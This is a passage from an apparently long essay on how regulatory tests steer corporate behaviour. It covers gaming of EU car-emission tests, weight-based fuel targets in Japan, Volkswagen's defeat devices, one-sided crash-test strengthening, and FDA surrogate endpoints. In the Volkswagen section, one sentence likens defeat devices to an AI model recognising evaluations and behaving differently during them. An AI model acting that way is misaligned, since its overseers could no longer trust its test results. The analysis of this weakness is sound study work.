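The mandate still had some effect. Lee and colleagues count zero-emission cars as a radical innovation that California's rules helped to bring about. General Motors began leasing its electric EV1 in 1996. Later versions of the mandate let companies sell credits to rivals that fell short of its requirements. In early 2013, Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, $11 million, after earning about $68 million from these credits that quarter. Without them, it would have made a loss.

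The case that the mandate advanced batteries is weaker. Lithium-ion batteries went on sale in 1991 for consumer electronics, and sales of laptops and phones paid for much of their early improvement. The mandate probably helped the companies that put batteries into cars more than it helped improve the batteries.

### Does the effort outlast the rule?

Firms patented much less after the mid-1970s, although the existing limits stayed in force through the 1980s and manufacturers continued to install converters. This suggests that research depends on the prospect of stricter limits. Emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars also leveled off between 1984 and 1993, while the standards for cars stayed the same.

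The United States has recently gone further by withdrawing rules. In June 2025, the federal government revoked its approval of California's plan to require rising sales of zero-emission cars. A law passed in July removed the fines for missing fuel-economy standards, and in February 2026 the EPA repealed its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. The limits on hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides remained.

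Carmakers quickly cut back their plans for electric cars. In October 2025, General Motors announced a $1.6 billion charge and told investors it expected electric cars to be adopted more slowly now that tax incentives had ended and emission rules were being loosened. In December, Ford announced charges of about $19.5 billion, largely related to scaling back its electric models.

This suggests that much of the investment depended on government policy, but not necessarily on the legal conditions for selling cars. Buyers lost a tax credit of up to $7,500 at the end of September 2025, and demand had already disappointed both companies. A fairer test would compare their spending on electric cars for the American market with their spending for Europe, where carmakers still face limits on carbon dioxide emissions.

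## Passing the test without cutting the harm: car emissions and crash tests

In 2007, the European Union announced its first binding limit on carbon dioxide from new cars. From 2015, the cars each company sold had to average no more than 130 grams per kilometer in the official test, which the EU expected to cut emissions by 18 percent. A company that missed its target could keep selling cars but had to pay a fine, so this was a weaker condition than the American exhaust limits. The fine was still large. Reynaert calculates that a company whose cars stayed at the 2007 average would have owed €1,280 per car, compared with an average car price of €22,250.

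No filter removes carbon dioxide from exhaust, so carmakers had to sell cars that burned less fuel or find a way to get better test results without doing so.

### A test that left room for tricks

The official figures came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle, which regulators had last amended in the 1990s. As in the American test, the car followed a set schedule of speeds on a dynamometer, part imitating city driving and part highway driving. In a separate coast-down test, the car rolled freely so that testers could measure how much the air and tires slowed it. The laboratory then set the dynamometer to match that resistance.

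Independent laboratories ran the tests, but the carmakers paid them, and the rules did not expressly forbid modified test cars. The economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee list some of the tricks in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2019). Carmakers removed optional equipment to save weight, took off side mirrors and roof racks, taped over body seams, and overinflated the tires. They could also tune an engine to run especially well at the exact test speeds.

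*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a report from the research organization International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compared official ratings with the actual fuel use of about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Real emissions were 8 percent above the official figure for cars from 2001 and 39 percent above it for cars from 2017. The table shows the report's estimates for the average new car in the EU. The gaps there are slightly smaller because the estimates rely on fuel records kept by German drivers.

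| Year | Official emissions (g/km) | Estimated real emissions (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

From 2007 to 2015, official emissions fell by 39 grams and real emissions by 16, so about 40 percent of the official improvement was real. In the six years before 2007, real emissions had fallen by only 2 grams. So real improvement and gaming both sped up, as the effort-splitting model predicts when a target gets tighter. The limit wasn't the only cause, because many countries also began to tax cars according to their official emissions.

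Some of the growth in the gap is arithmetic, since the same difference in grams is a larger percentage of a smaller official figure. This effect is small. If the 12-gram difference of 2001 had never changed, the gap in 2017 would have been 10 percent. Air conditioning explains a little more, because testers left it off and more cars now have it. Tietge and colleagues cite several studies that attribute most of the growth to carmakers exploiting the test. In one, independent organizations measured higher air and tire resistance than the carmakers had reported for the same test.

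The timing also suggests gaming. The gap tended to jump when a company redesigned a model, which is when engineers can adapt a car to the test. It stopped growing after 2015, when carmakers had met one target and the next was not due until 2020. In 2017 official emissions did not fall, for the first time on record. The plateau may also have other causes, including closer scrutiny after the Volkswagen scandal, lower diesel sales, and carmakers running out of ways to game the test.

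Reynaert and Sallee found much the same pattern among other drivers, using data from 66 million fuel station visits by Dutch motorists, most of them in company cars. The gap between official and actual fuel consumption was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007 but exceeded 50 percent for 2014 models. They estimate that about 65 percent of the official gains in fuel economy since the new policies were false.

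Reynaert's own study used these results to separate real improvements in technology from gaming of the test. Between the announcement and 2011, carmakers cut official emissions by 14 percent without selling smaller cars. According to official figures, their technology was improving twice as fast as before, but only 30 percent of the extra improvement was measurable on the road. In Reynaert's simulation of the fully enforced limit, actual emissions fell by 5 percent instead of the intended 18.

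### Did buyers lose?

Tietge and colleagues estimate that the gap cost the average buyer of a new car about €400 a year in unexpected fuel. Reynaert and Sallee nevertheless conclude that buyers gained from the gaming overall, even if they fully believed the ratings. Gaming was cheaper than real compliance, and carmakers passed on some of the savings through lower prices. In most of Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, the benefit from lower prices was roughly ten times the loss from choosing the wrong car.

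That conclusion depends on what honest carmakers would have done. In the simulations, they meet the limit by selling more of their efficient models, which pushes people into cars they like less. But Reynaert found that real carmakers relied on technology and gaming, not on changing their mix of sales. Honest compliance through better technology might have hurt buyers less than in the simulations, and the benefit of gaming would then be smaller.

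Other people clearly lost. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that the emission cuts that existed only on paper would have been worth $1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014, valuing carbon at $40 a ton. Governments in 11 countries that based car taxes on official emissions lost a total of about €10 billion in 2016, according to research that Tietge and colleagues cite. Carmakers that reported realistic figures also had to spend more than their rivals to meet the same limit.

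Reynaert finds that the limit cost buyers and carmakers more than its carbon savings were worth. Its benefits slightly exceed its costs only if they also include gains such as less local pollution and fuel savings that buyers had undervalued. Reynaert argues that stricter enforcement would have raised car prices further but cut emissions by much more, making the policy worthwhile.

### Adding weight to get an easier target

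A carmaker can also pass by changing the product so that it faces a lower standard. Japan, for example, sets fuel-economy targets that drop in steps as cars get heavier. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car under 1,200 kilograms must travel 18 kilometers on a liter of fuel, while one at or above that weight needs only 16. The maker of a car that weighs 1,190 kilograms and gets 16 kilometers per liter could pass by adding 10 kilograms instead of redesigning the engine.

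In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (working paper 2014, journal article 2018), Ito and Sallee compared the number of cars at the weights where the target became easier with the number expected if weights were spread smoothly. They estimated that carmakers had made 10 percent of Japanese vehicles heavier in response to the rule, by an average of 110 kilograms.

This kind of gaming requires no false measurement. A car can meet its target and still burn more fuel than it would have without the added weight. The extra weight also makes the car more dangerous to people outside it. Ito and Sallee put the resulting loss at around $1 billion a year, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope estimate based on the value of the lives lost in crashes.

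The added weight averages 11 kilograms across all Japanese vehicles, or about 1 percent of the weight of a one-ton car. It therefore probably had little direct effect on the country's fuel use, and most of the improvement in fuel economy should have remained. Some was still lost, because makers of the heavier cars did not have to make the improvements that the stricter target would have required.

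Easier targets for heavy cars are reasonable because a single target for all cars would demand very expensive changes to some and almost none to others. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, Japan's weight-based rule was more efficient than a single target, although the added weight canceled part of the benefit. A single target with trading was even more efficient, because companies that could improve their cars cheaply did more and sold the surplus to the others.

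Europe's carbon dioxide limit also depended on weight, but it rose smoothly, by 4.6 grams per kilometer for every extra 100 kilograms. Reynaert found no general change in the attributes of European cars by 2011. The main problem was instead that a company that sold more small cars received a stricter target, which removed much of the reward for selling them. Reynaert estimates that under a single target, companies would have shifted their sales toward cleaner cars, and actual emissions would have fallen by 11 percent instead of 5.

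National interests help explain the choice. German carmakers sold heavier cars than French and Italian carmakers did. The German government lobbied for a steep slope, the French and Italian governments wanted no slope, and the final rule was a compromise.

### Software that recognizes the test

Volkswagen went beyond exploiting loose rules and broke American law. Its diesel cars contained a defeat device, software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls on fully only during them. Laboratory tests are easy to recognize because every car follows the same schedule of speeds. AI evaluations have the same weakness if a model can distinguish them from ordinary use.

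EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. On the road, those with 2-liter engines emitted up to 40 times the limit on nitrogen oxides, and those with 3-liter engines up to nine times. *Beyond a One-Time Scandal* (Schmidt, 2016) gives the limit as 70 milligrams per mile, so the worst cars emitted up to 2.8 grams per mile, seven times the limit Congress originally set for 1976 cars.

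Volkswagen sold about 11 million cars with the device worldwide. In Europe, where the limit was looser, the cars emitted an average of 0.85 grams of NOx per kilometer in road tests, against a limit of 0.18, according to *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles* (Chossière, Malina and colleagues, 2017).

Other companies' diesels also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and the gentleness of the European test can't explain most of the excess. *Does the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) really fail to capture the NOx emissions of diesel cars in Europe?* used road measurements from conditions similar to those in the laboratory, and the typical diesel's emissions were still about three times its laboratory result. Gasoline cars' road emissions were close to their laboratory results and stayed within their limits. The study concludes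 that the likelier cause of the diesels' excess is the improper use of software or other strategies to defeat the test.

Estimates of the resulting deaths vary widely, mainly because they cover different vehicles. *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health*, by Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015), covers only Volkswagen's cars in the United States, while a study by Chossière and colleagues covers its cars in Germany. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute's *5,000 deaths annually from dieselgate in Europe* covers all diesel cars and vans in Europe. A global study by Susan Anenberg and colleagues, which the Stockholm Environment Institute summarizes, also includes trucks and buses. *Health impacts of diesel vehicles suspected of using prohibited defeat devices*, by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, covers vehicles that emit more than twice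 the legal limit.

| Excess emissions from | Deaths occurring in | Estimated early deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen diesels in the US, 2008–2015 | United States | 59 (range 10–150) | Barrett and colleagues |
| Volkswagen diesels in Germany | Europe | 1,200 | Chossière and colleagues |
| All diesel cars and vans in Europe | Europe | About 5,000 a year | Norwegian Meteorological Institute |
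| All diesel vehicles in major markets | Worldwide | 38,000 in 2015 | SEI |
| Suspected defeat-device diesels, 2009–2040 | EU and UK | 205,000 (range 123,000–356,000) | CREA |

CREA's total looks much larger than the others because it covers 32 years. CREA estimates that 124,000 of the deaths occurred in the years up to 2025, or 7,000 to 8,000 a year, which is not far from the Norwegian estimate. But CREA infers cheating from high emissions and has not found illegal software in every model it counts. CREA says the study was commissioned by ClientEarth, an environmental law group that campaigns on the issue.

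The device undid very little of the American progress in cutting exhaust emissions, because less than half a percent of the country's cars had it. In Europe, about half of all cars were diesels, and they emitted four to seven times as much nitrogen oxide on the road as in official tests. Much of the reduction that European regulators recorded for diesels therefore never happened, though the reduction for gasoline cars was real.

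Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, more than nine times Barrett and colleagues' $450 million estimate of the cost of the early deaths. It also had to repair the cars or buy them back. Europe was less strict, and the campaign group Transport & Environment estimates in *Dieselgate 10-year anniversary* that up to 19.1 million vehicles there probably still have defeat devices.

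### Moving the test onto the road

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it would begin screening for defeat devices. The EU made two larger changes. In September 2017, it began replacing its old laboratory cycle with a more realistic one, the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure. It also introduced road tests for nitrogen oxides, which became mandatory for most new cars in September 2019. In these tests, portable instruments measure the exhaust as the car drives in ordinary traffic. A car can no longer pass with a device that turns on its emission controls only in the laboratory, so the cheapest way to pass is more likely to be a system that works on the road.

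The EU has required every new car since January 2021 to record its fuel use on a built-in meter, so regulators can compare official ratings with actual driving for whole fleets. Tietge and colleagues note that the European Commission must consider in 2027 whether to adjust each carmaker's average for real-world performance, starting in 2030. Until such a rule takes effect, regulators can use the meters to detect gaming, but the readings do not affect whether a carmaker meets its target.

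In March 2024, the Commission published its first results from the meters, for cars registered in 2021. Gasoline and diesel cars emitted about 20 percent more carbon dioxide than their official ratings, about half the gap that Tietge and colleagues found in 2017. Some of that drop comes from the new test, which gives higher official figures for the same car and so narrows the gap even if the car burns just as much fuel on the road.

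Plug-in hybrids did much worse, emitting about 3.5 times their official figure. These cars can run on either a battery or a fuel engine, and their rating depends on an assumed share of electric driving. If owners rarely charge them, the rating is far too low, even if the carmaker tested them honestly. The EU has since lowered the assumed electric share. The Government of the Netherlands' *Real world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (2025) predicts that this will narrow the gap, mostly by making the official figures more realistic.

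The Dutch report also finds, using business drivers' fuel-card data, that the gap for gasoline and diesel cars has been growing again since 2022. For electric cars, energy use on the road has risen while the official figure has fallen. A growing gap could be a sign that carmakers are gaming the test again, but heavier cars and faster driving may also contribute. TNO, the Dutch research institute that analyzed the fuel-card data, attributes the rise in diesel cars' real emissions since 2022 largely to their increasing weight (TNO, 2025). Few people in the Netherlands now buy diesels, so the effect on total emissions is small.

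### Cars that were stronger on one side

Crash tests can also encourage companies to improve only what the tester measures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rates cars from poor to good. A company can still sell a car with a bad rating, but a good rating can help the car win a safety award.

In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. This imitates the front corner hitting a tree or a pole. The test is hard because the barrier misses the car's main front structure. At first, only about 10 percent of the vehicles earned a good rating. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating after those changes.

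The institute then repeated the test on the passenger's side with seven small SUVs that all had good ratings on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating there. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches farther into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened. On the Nissan Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

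One-sided strengthening does not explain every lower rating. The Buick Encore's structure performed almost identically on both sides, and the car lost points because the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags. The parts that hold the pedals and steering wheel also make cars slightly stronger on the driver's side. But four of the seven had much more intrusion on the passenger's side. Two of these looked symmetrical even after engineers removed the bumper covers, which suggests that their makers used stronger or thicker material on one side.

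An older test covers 40 percent of the car's width, and countries where people drive on the left run it on the opposite side. The RAV4 did well when the institute ran this test on the passenger's side. The car's maker had a reason to protect both sides in that kind of crash but only one side in the narrower crash, which no other organization tested.

The institute's chief research officer, David Zuby, was not surprised and said the institute had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if this let them improve more vehicles quickly. That is a fair defense, because every car has a driver and many have no front passenger, and it makes the first few years look more like a sensible order of work than a deception. Still, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and carmakers had little reason to improve the passenger side until someone tested it.

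IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. In one later round, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. By 2023 almost every vehicle the institute tested earned a good rating on both sides, and in 2024 it combined the two results into one rating.

The driver-side improvements appear to have saved lives. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) found that drivers of vehicles rated good were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor, after adjusting for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver characteristics. The benefit is probably larger in the narrow crashes that the test imitates, but federal records do not identify those crashes. Some of the difference could come from other safety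 improvements in the same vehicles.

IIHS (2026) estimates that five of its crash tests together saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. Its researchers calculated how many more people would have died if the share of vehicles with good ratings had never risen. This assumes that carmakers would have made none of these improvements without the tests, so the true number is probably lower.

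## How approval criteria steer research: medicines

A drug company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that trials have shown it to be safe and effective, whereas a carmaker can sell a car that does badly in the insurers' crash tests. The FDA's rule is one of the oldest major bans still in force that lift only when a product passes a test, and economists have argued for half a century about how it affects research.

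Congress created the approval requirement for drugs in two stages. The first, a 1938 law, required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. They could start selling it if the agency did not object within 60 days. Companies could also hand out unapproved drugs for "investigational" use with almost no supervision. According to *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977), about 20,000 Americans received thalidomide this way. The FDA had kept the drug, a sedative that causes severe birth defects, off the market.

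In 1962, after thalidomide had harmed thousands of babies in other countries, Congress added a second criterion. Companies now had to show through well-controlled studies that a drug did what they claimed. The FDA also gained control over trials in humans, and its failure to respond no longer counted as approval. Seidman illustrates the change with Parke-Davis, which submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anesthetic in 1968.

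### Fewer new drugs for more money

The number of new drugs fell sharply. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas counted new chemical entities, which are drugs based on a compound that nobody has sold before.

| Period | New chemical entities | Their share of prescription drug sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | 233 | 20.0% |
| 1962–1966 | 93 | 8.6% |
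| 1967–1971 | 76 | 5.5% |

Research spending rose severalfold over roughly the same years. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a new drug cost $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972. In the 1950s, about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market, compared with fewer than one in ten by the 1970s. The spending model predicts this pattern when a test gets harder but is still worth passing. The match proves little, though, because spending might also have risen without the law.

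In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the law for the entire drop in new drugs, from about 42 a year before 1963 to 16 a year afterwards. He forecast how many would have appeared after 1962 without the law, using an equation that linked new drugs to the demand for medicines between 1948 and 1962, and attributed the whole gap between the forecast and the real number to the law. By his estimate, consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but lost $350 million to $450 million a year through fewer new drugs, less information and weaker competition.

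The main objection is that the gap also includes the effects of everything else that changed after 1962. Researchers may have already made the easier discoveries. Thalidomide made doctors and companies more cautious, regardless of what the law required. Better methods for detecting toxic effects also made testing more expensive, and companies would have adopted some of them even without the law.

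The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had held steady. The second point is doubtful, because experts disagreed about which drugs were important, and most academic lists showed a decline. The shrinking share of sales also suggests that the decline was not limited to trivial drugs.

Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is also questionable. He relied partly on expert ratings suggesting that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law. When the FDA reviewed drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it eventually judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Many of those were combinations or versions of older drugs, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but patients were clearly taking a lot of medicines that did not work.

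Grabowski and colleagues looked for a country that had experienced the same scientific and commercial changes without the American law, and chose Britain. Britain had a similar drug industry and had also sold thalidomide, but until 1971 British companies did not have to prove that a drug worked. The number of new drugs fell in Britain as well, which the head of the FDA took as a sign that researchers everywhere were running out of ideas. But much of the British decline was in drugs discovered in America, so the American law could have caused that part of it.

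To reduce this problem, they compared the number of drugs each country's own industry discovered for a given amount of research spending. This number fell in Britain too, but they found no statistically detectable break in the trend when Britain began reviewing drugs for safety in 1963, whereas the American trend broke sharply after 1962. The law therefore probably made each new drug more expensive, but Peltzman was wrong to attribute the entire decline to it.

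Some of the delay came from the regulator rather than its approval criterion. FDA staff told Seidman that one official with the power to block heart drugs distrusted anything companies said and thought there were enough drugs already. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. Critics cited practolol as a heart drug that British patients could get and Americans could not, but it was a poor example because it damaged some patients' eyes and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s.

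The cost of passing also affected which firms did the research. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), Grabowski and Vernon found that drug innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. This fits the prediction that a harder test drives out the firms furthest from passing.

### What happened when device rules got easier

The 1962 law applied to every new drug, so there were no unaffected American drugs to compare. Medical devices provide a better experiment because the FDA has changed the rules for some types and not others. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. A company with a Class III device, the riskiest kind, generally has to submit clinical evidence. A company with a Class II device usually only has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most Class I devices need no review. In a survey of mostly young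 companies, getting a device through the FDA process cost an average of $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 types of device that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear soft contact lenses. He compared them with similar types whose class had not changed. Patents and applications to sell new devices rose by 140 to 315 percent relative to the comparison groups, though each type had started with only about eight patents and one application a year.

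Applications jumped immediately, probably because companies already had products that had not been worth the cost of approval. Patents rose gradually over several years, which suggests new research. Companies with the least experience of the FDA increased their applications by about 850 percent, compared with 50 percent for the most experienced.

So an easier condition led to more investment, at least for these devices. Rogers also studied devices that moved from Class II to Class I, where most no longer needed permission. Patents rose by 62 percent, but this increase was not statistically significant against his preferred comparison group. Going from a hard test to a moderate one seems to have mattered more than going from a moderate test to none, although the two changes applied to different devices.

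The effect on harm is less clear. After the move to Class II, Rogers found no consistent change in deaths and serious injuries, but his preferred estimate suggests more hospitalizations. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* described the injury results in an earlier version of the study as mixed and somewhat noisy. After the move to Class I, hospitalizations fell by 61 to 71 percent.

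Rogers thinks this fall happened because manufacturers lost some protection against lawsuits, which FDA clearance had given them until the review ended. Two of his findings support this. Safety improved more at large companies, which cannot escape damages as easily by going bankrupt. It did not improve in a later round of deregulation, in 2015, when the manufacturers had no such protection to lose. A test can therefore make a product less safe if passing it excuses the manufacturer from paying for injuries.

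These results apply to familiar products, not to radically new implants. The FDA picked devices it already considered relatively safe, and Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II makes it more dangerous unless the type has existed for at least about 30 years.

Stricter testing also helps doctors learn which devices work, a benefit that patent counts don't measure. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used differences between European and American rules to weigh this benefit against the cost and delay of testing. In their model, American policy was close to optimal, while Europe would have gained from more testing.

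The clarity of a criterion matters as well as its difficulty. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34 percent) longer than those that followed. A delay of that length adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing such a device to market. The novelty of the technology made little difference to the wait, but approval was considerably faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines. The first company seems to spend the extra time working out what the test is, which benefits its rivals. Small companies were less likely to go first.

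### Why companies prefer cancers with quick trials

The cost of a test affects how much research companies do, and the time it takes affects what they study. In cancer research, a drug has usually been considered effective if it helps patients live longer. To show this, researchers have to wait until enough patients have died, which takes much less time in advanced cancer than in early cancer.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, give two prostate cancer trials as an example. A company paid for a three-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread to other parts of the body. The government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had not spread.

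Patents make the long trial especially unattractive. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file when they discover a compound, long before they can sell it. If a company filed on the day its trial began, a three-year trial would leave 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial would leave two. US law can restore some of the lost time, but not most of it in a case like this. Managers who care too much about the next few years would also avoid long trials. Budish and colleagues could not tell which cause matters more.

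One study matched records of cancer trials between 1973 and 2011 to the survival rates of the patients eligible to join them. It covered 201 groups of patients, such as those with lung cancer that had not spread. About 10 percent of patients whose cancer had spread widely lived for at least five years, and nearly 12,000 trials enrolled such patients. When the cancer had not spread, about 70 percent lived that long, and just over 6,000 trials enrolled these patients. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials, and the number of patients did not explain the difference.

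This pattern could have causes other than the approval criterion. Dying patients may be more willing to try new drugs, or early cancers may offer fewer scientific opportunities. To separate these from the criterion's effect, Budish and colleagues needed to study cancers for which the FDA accepted a quicker test.

### Counting blood cells instead of deaths

The FDA has long accepted surrogate endpoints for leukemias and lymphomas, which are cancers of the blood and lymph system. Surrogate endpoints are laboratory or imaging measures that stand in for survival or for how patients feel and function. For example, a doctor can count the cells in a leukemia patient's blood and bone marrow and see within months whether the disease has gone into remission. Among the 39 drug approvals that could be checked, 92 percent of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53 percent of those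 for other cancers.

If the long wait for survival results discourages research, surrogates should matter most where patients live longest. The data fit this prediction. Blood cancers had about 112 percent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. Trials became rarer as survival improved for other cancers, but not for blood cancers. Among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials.

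The last result weakens the most obvious objection, that blood cancers are simply easier to study, because then the fast-killing ones should also have attracted extra research. The slower blood cancers alone could still be easier to study, but that is a much narrower explanation. From the same comparison, Budish and colleagues estimate that shortening a drug's route to market by a year raises research by 7 to 23 percent.

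A government that cared only about patients would also prefer projects that finished sooner, other things being equal, so this alone does not show that companies do too little slow research. The researchers therefore compared publicly and privately funded trials. When survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6 percent fewer public trials and about 13 percent fewer private ones. Of roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all were publicly funded.

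Cancer prevention follows the same pattern, though there are few cases. The FDA had approved six drugs or vaccines to prevent cancer. Four were approved on surrogate measures, including the vaccines against cervical cancer, whose makers showed that they prevented infection with the virus that causes it. Public money paid for the main trials of the other two. No company had brought a cancer prevention drug to market by paying for a trial long enough to see who got cancer.

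Among the cases examined so far, this is the best evidence that a criterion changes what people research, because it includes 201 groups of patients, two kinds of test and a specific prediction about where the difference should appear. In the earlier cases, car exhaust limits coincided with other changes, and there was only one American cluster munition policy to study.

### 890,000 years of life

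Budish and colleagues then estimated how much longer patients would have lived if trials for every cancer had been as short as those for blood cancers. First they measured how much five-year survival improved between 1973 and 2003. Among cancers with very low survival in 1973, blood cancers and other cancers improved about equally. The higher the survival rate was in 1973, the less other cancers improved compared with blood cancers.

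The gap averaged 13.2 percentage points. In the data, raising the chance of surviving five years from zero to 100% corresponded to 8.1 more years of life, so a 13.2-point gap meant about 1.07 years lost per patient. For all Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003, the total is about 890,000 lost years of life, or $89 billion if each year is valued at $100,000.

The 95 percent confidence interval is very wide, running from $7 billion to $172 billion, or from 70,000 to 1.7 million years of life. The estimate also depends on other cancers having surrogates as good as a blood count. If a scan of a breast tumor predicts survival less well than a marrow sample does in leukemia, then approving drugs on scans would bring more research but a smaller gain in survival.

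Even so, the blood cancer results show that a proxy can work well, although dud rates and laboratory emissions were often loopholes. An easier criterion attracted research to patients whom companies had neglected, and those patients lived longer. It worked because remission in these cancers is closely related to survival.

### Approval first, proof later

The FDA has used much weaker surrogates too. In 1992 it introduced accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions without good treatments. A company can sell such a drug once trials show an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit exists. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

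Most of these approvals are for cancer drugs, where the usual surrogates are whether tumors shrink and how long patients go without the disease getting worse. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that both measures have only a weak to moderate connection with survival or quality of life. A drug can shrink a tumor for a few months without helping the patient live longer, and its side effects can make those months worse.

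In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed up 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug in one use. Companies had had more than five years to finish the confirmatory trials. According to *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), by the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), 43 percent (about 20) had shown a clinical benefit, while the FDA had converted 63 percent (29) to regular approval. Another 22 percent had left the market, and 15 percent were still in trials after a median of 6.3 years. At least nine uses therefore received regular approval without a trial showing that patients lived longer or better.

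Some of the other 57 percent may still help patients. Some trials were unfinished, and a trial can miss a real gain in survival if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when they get worse. But OncLive notes that the study may also have made the drugs look better than they are, because where confirmatory trials were unfinished, Liu and colleagues used whatever survival and quality-of-life results had appeared.

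Supporters of the program measure it differently. In *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), who worked for the drug company Amgen, call it largely successful because the FDA had converted half of all accelerated approvals to regular ones, in a median of 3.2 years. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* found that 61 percent of 167 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs since 1992 had become regular ones by August 2024, and 19 percent had been withdrawn.

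Conversion is a poor measure of success, though, because the FDA often bases it on another surrogate. Naci and colleagues report that this happened in more than half of cases. A drug that first won approval because it shrank tumors can win regular approval because it delayed their growth, without anyone having to test whether patients lived longer.

### Aducanumab

The best-known dispute over a surrogate concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen, an American company, had developed it to clear amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an early analysis predicted they would fail. More complete data showed slightly slower mental decline at the highest dose in one trial but not in the other.

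In November 2020, none of the FDA's 11 outside advisers accepted the favorable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. The FDA still granted accelerated approval in June 2021, using plaque removal as the surrogate. Three advisers resigned. The agency gave Biogen until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. About four in ten patients on the high dose had developed swelling or small bleeds in the brain, mostly without symptoms.

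Few patients took aducanumab. In April 2022, Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, decided to pay for it only in clinical trials. Like the makers of the CBU-105 bomb, Biogen had passed the official test, but an important buyer wanted something else. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, so nobody learned whether it helped patients.

Clearing amyloid may still have some value as a surrogate. A rival drug, lecanemab, also clears it, and in a trial with nearly 1,800 patients it slowed decline by 27 percent over 18 months. The difference was less than half a point on an 18-point scale, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice it. But the result was clear enough for the FDA to grant lecanemab regular approval in July 2023.

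### Do patients gain from the early start?

A drug that might work now is more useful to someone with months to live than one that is certain to work but won't arrive for four years. Imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukemia, reached patients early through accelerated approval. Any count of failed drugs should be weighed against such successes.

Naci and colleagues were the first to attempt this for cancer drugs. They took 90 uses approved from 2012 to 2020 and estimated how many Medicare patients received a drug for each use between accelerated approval and the final decision. They then used trial results to calculate how much longer those patients lived than they would have on the older treatments.

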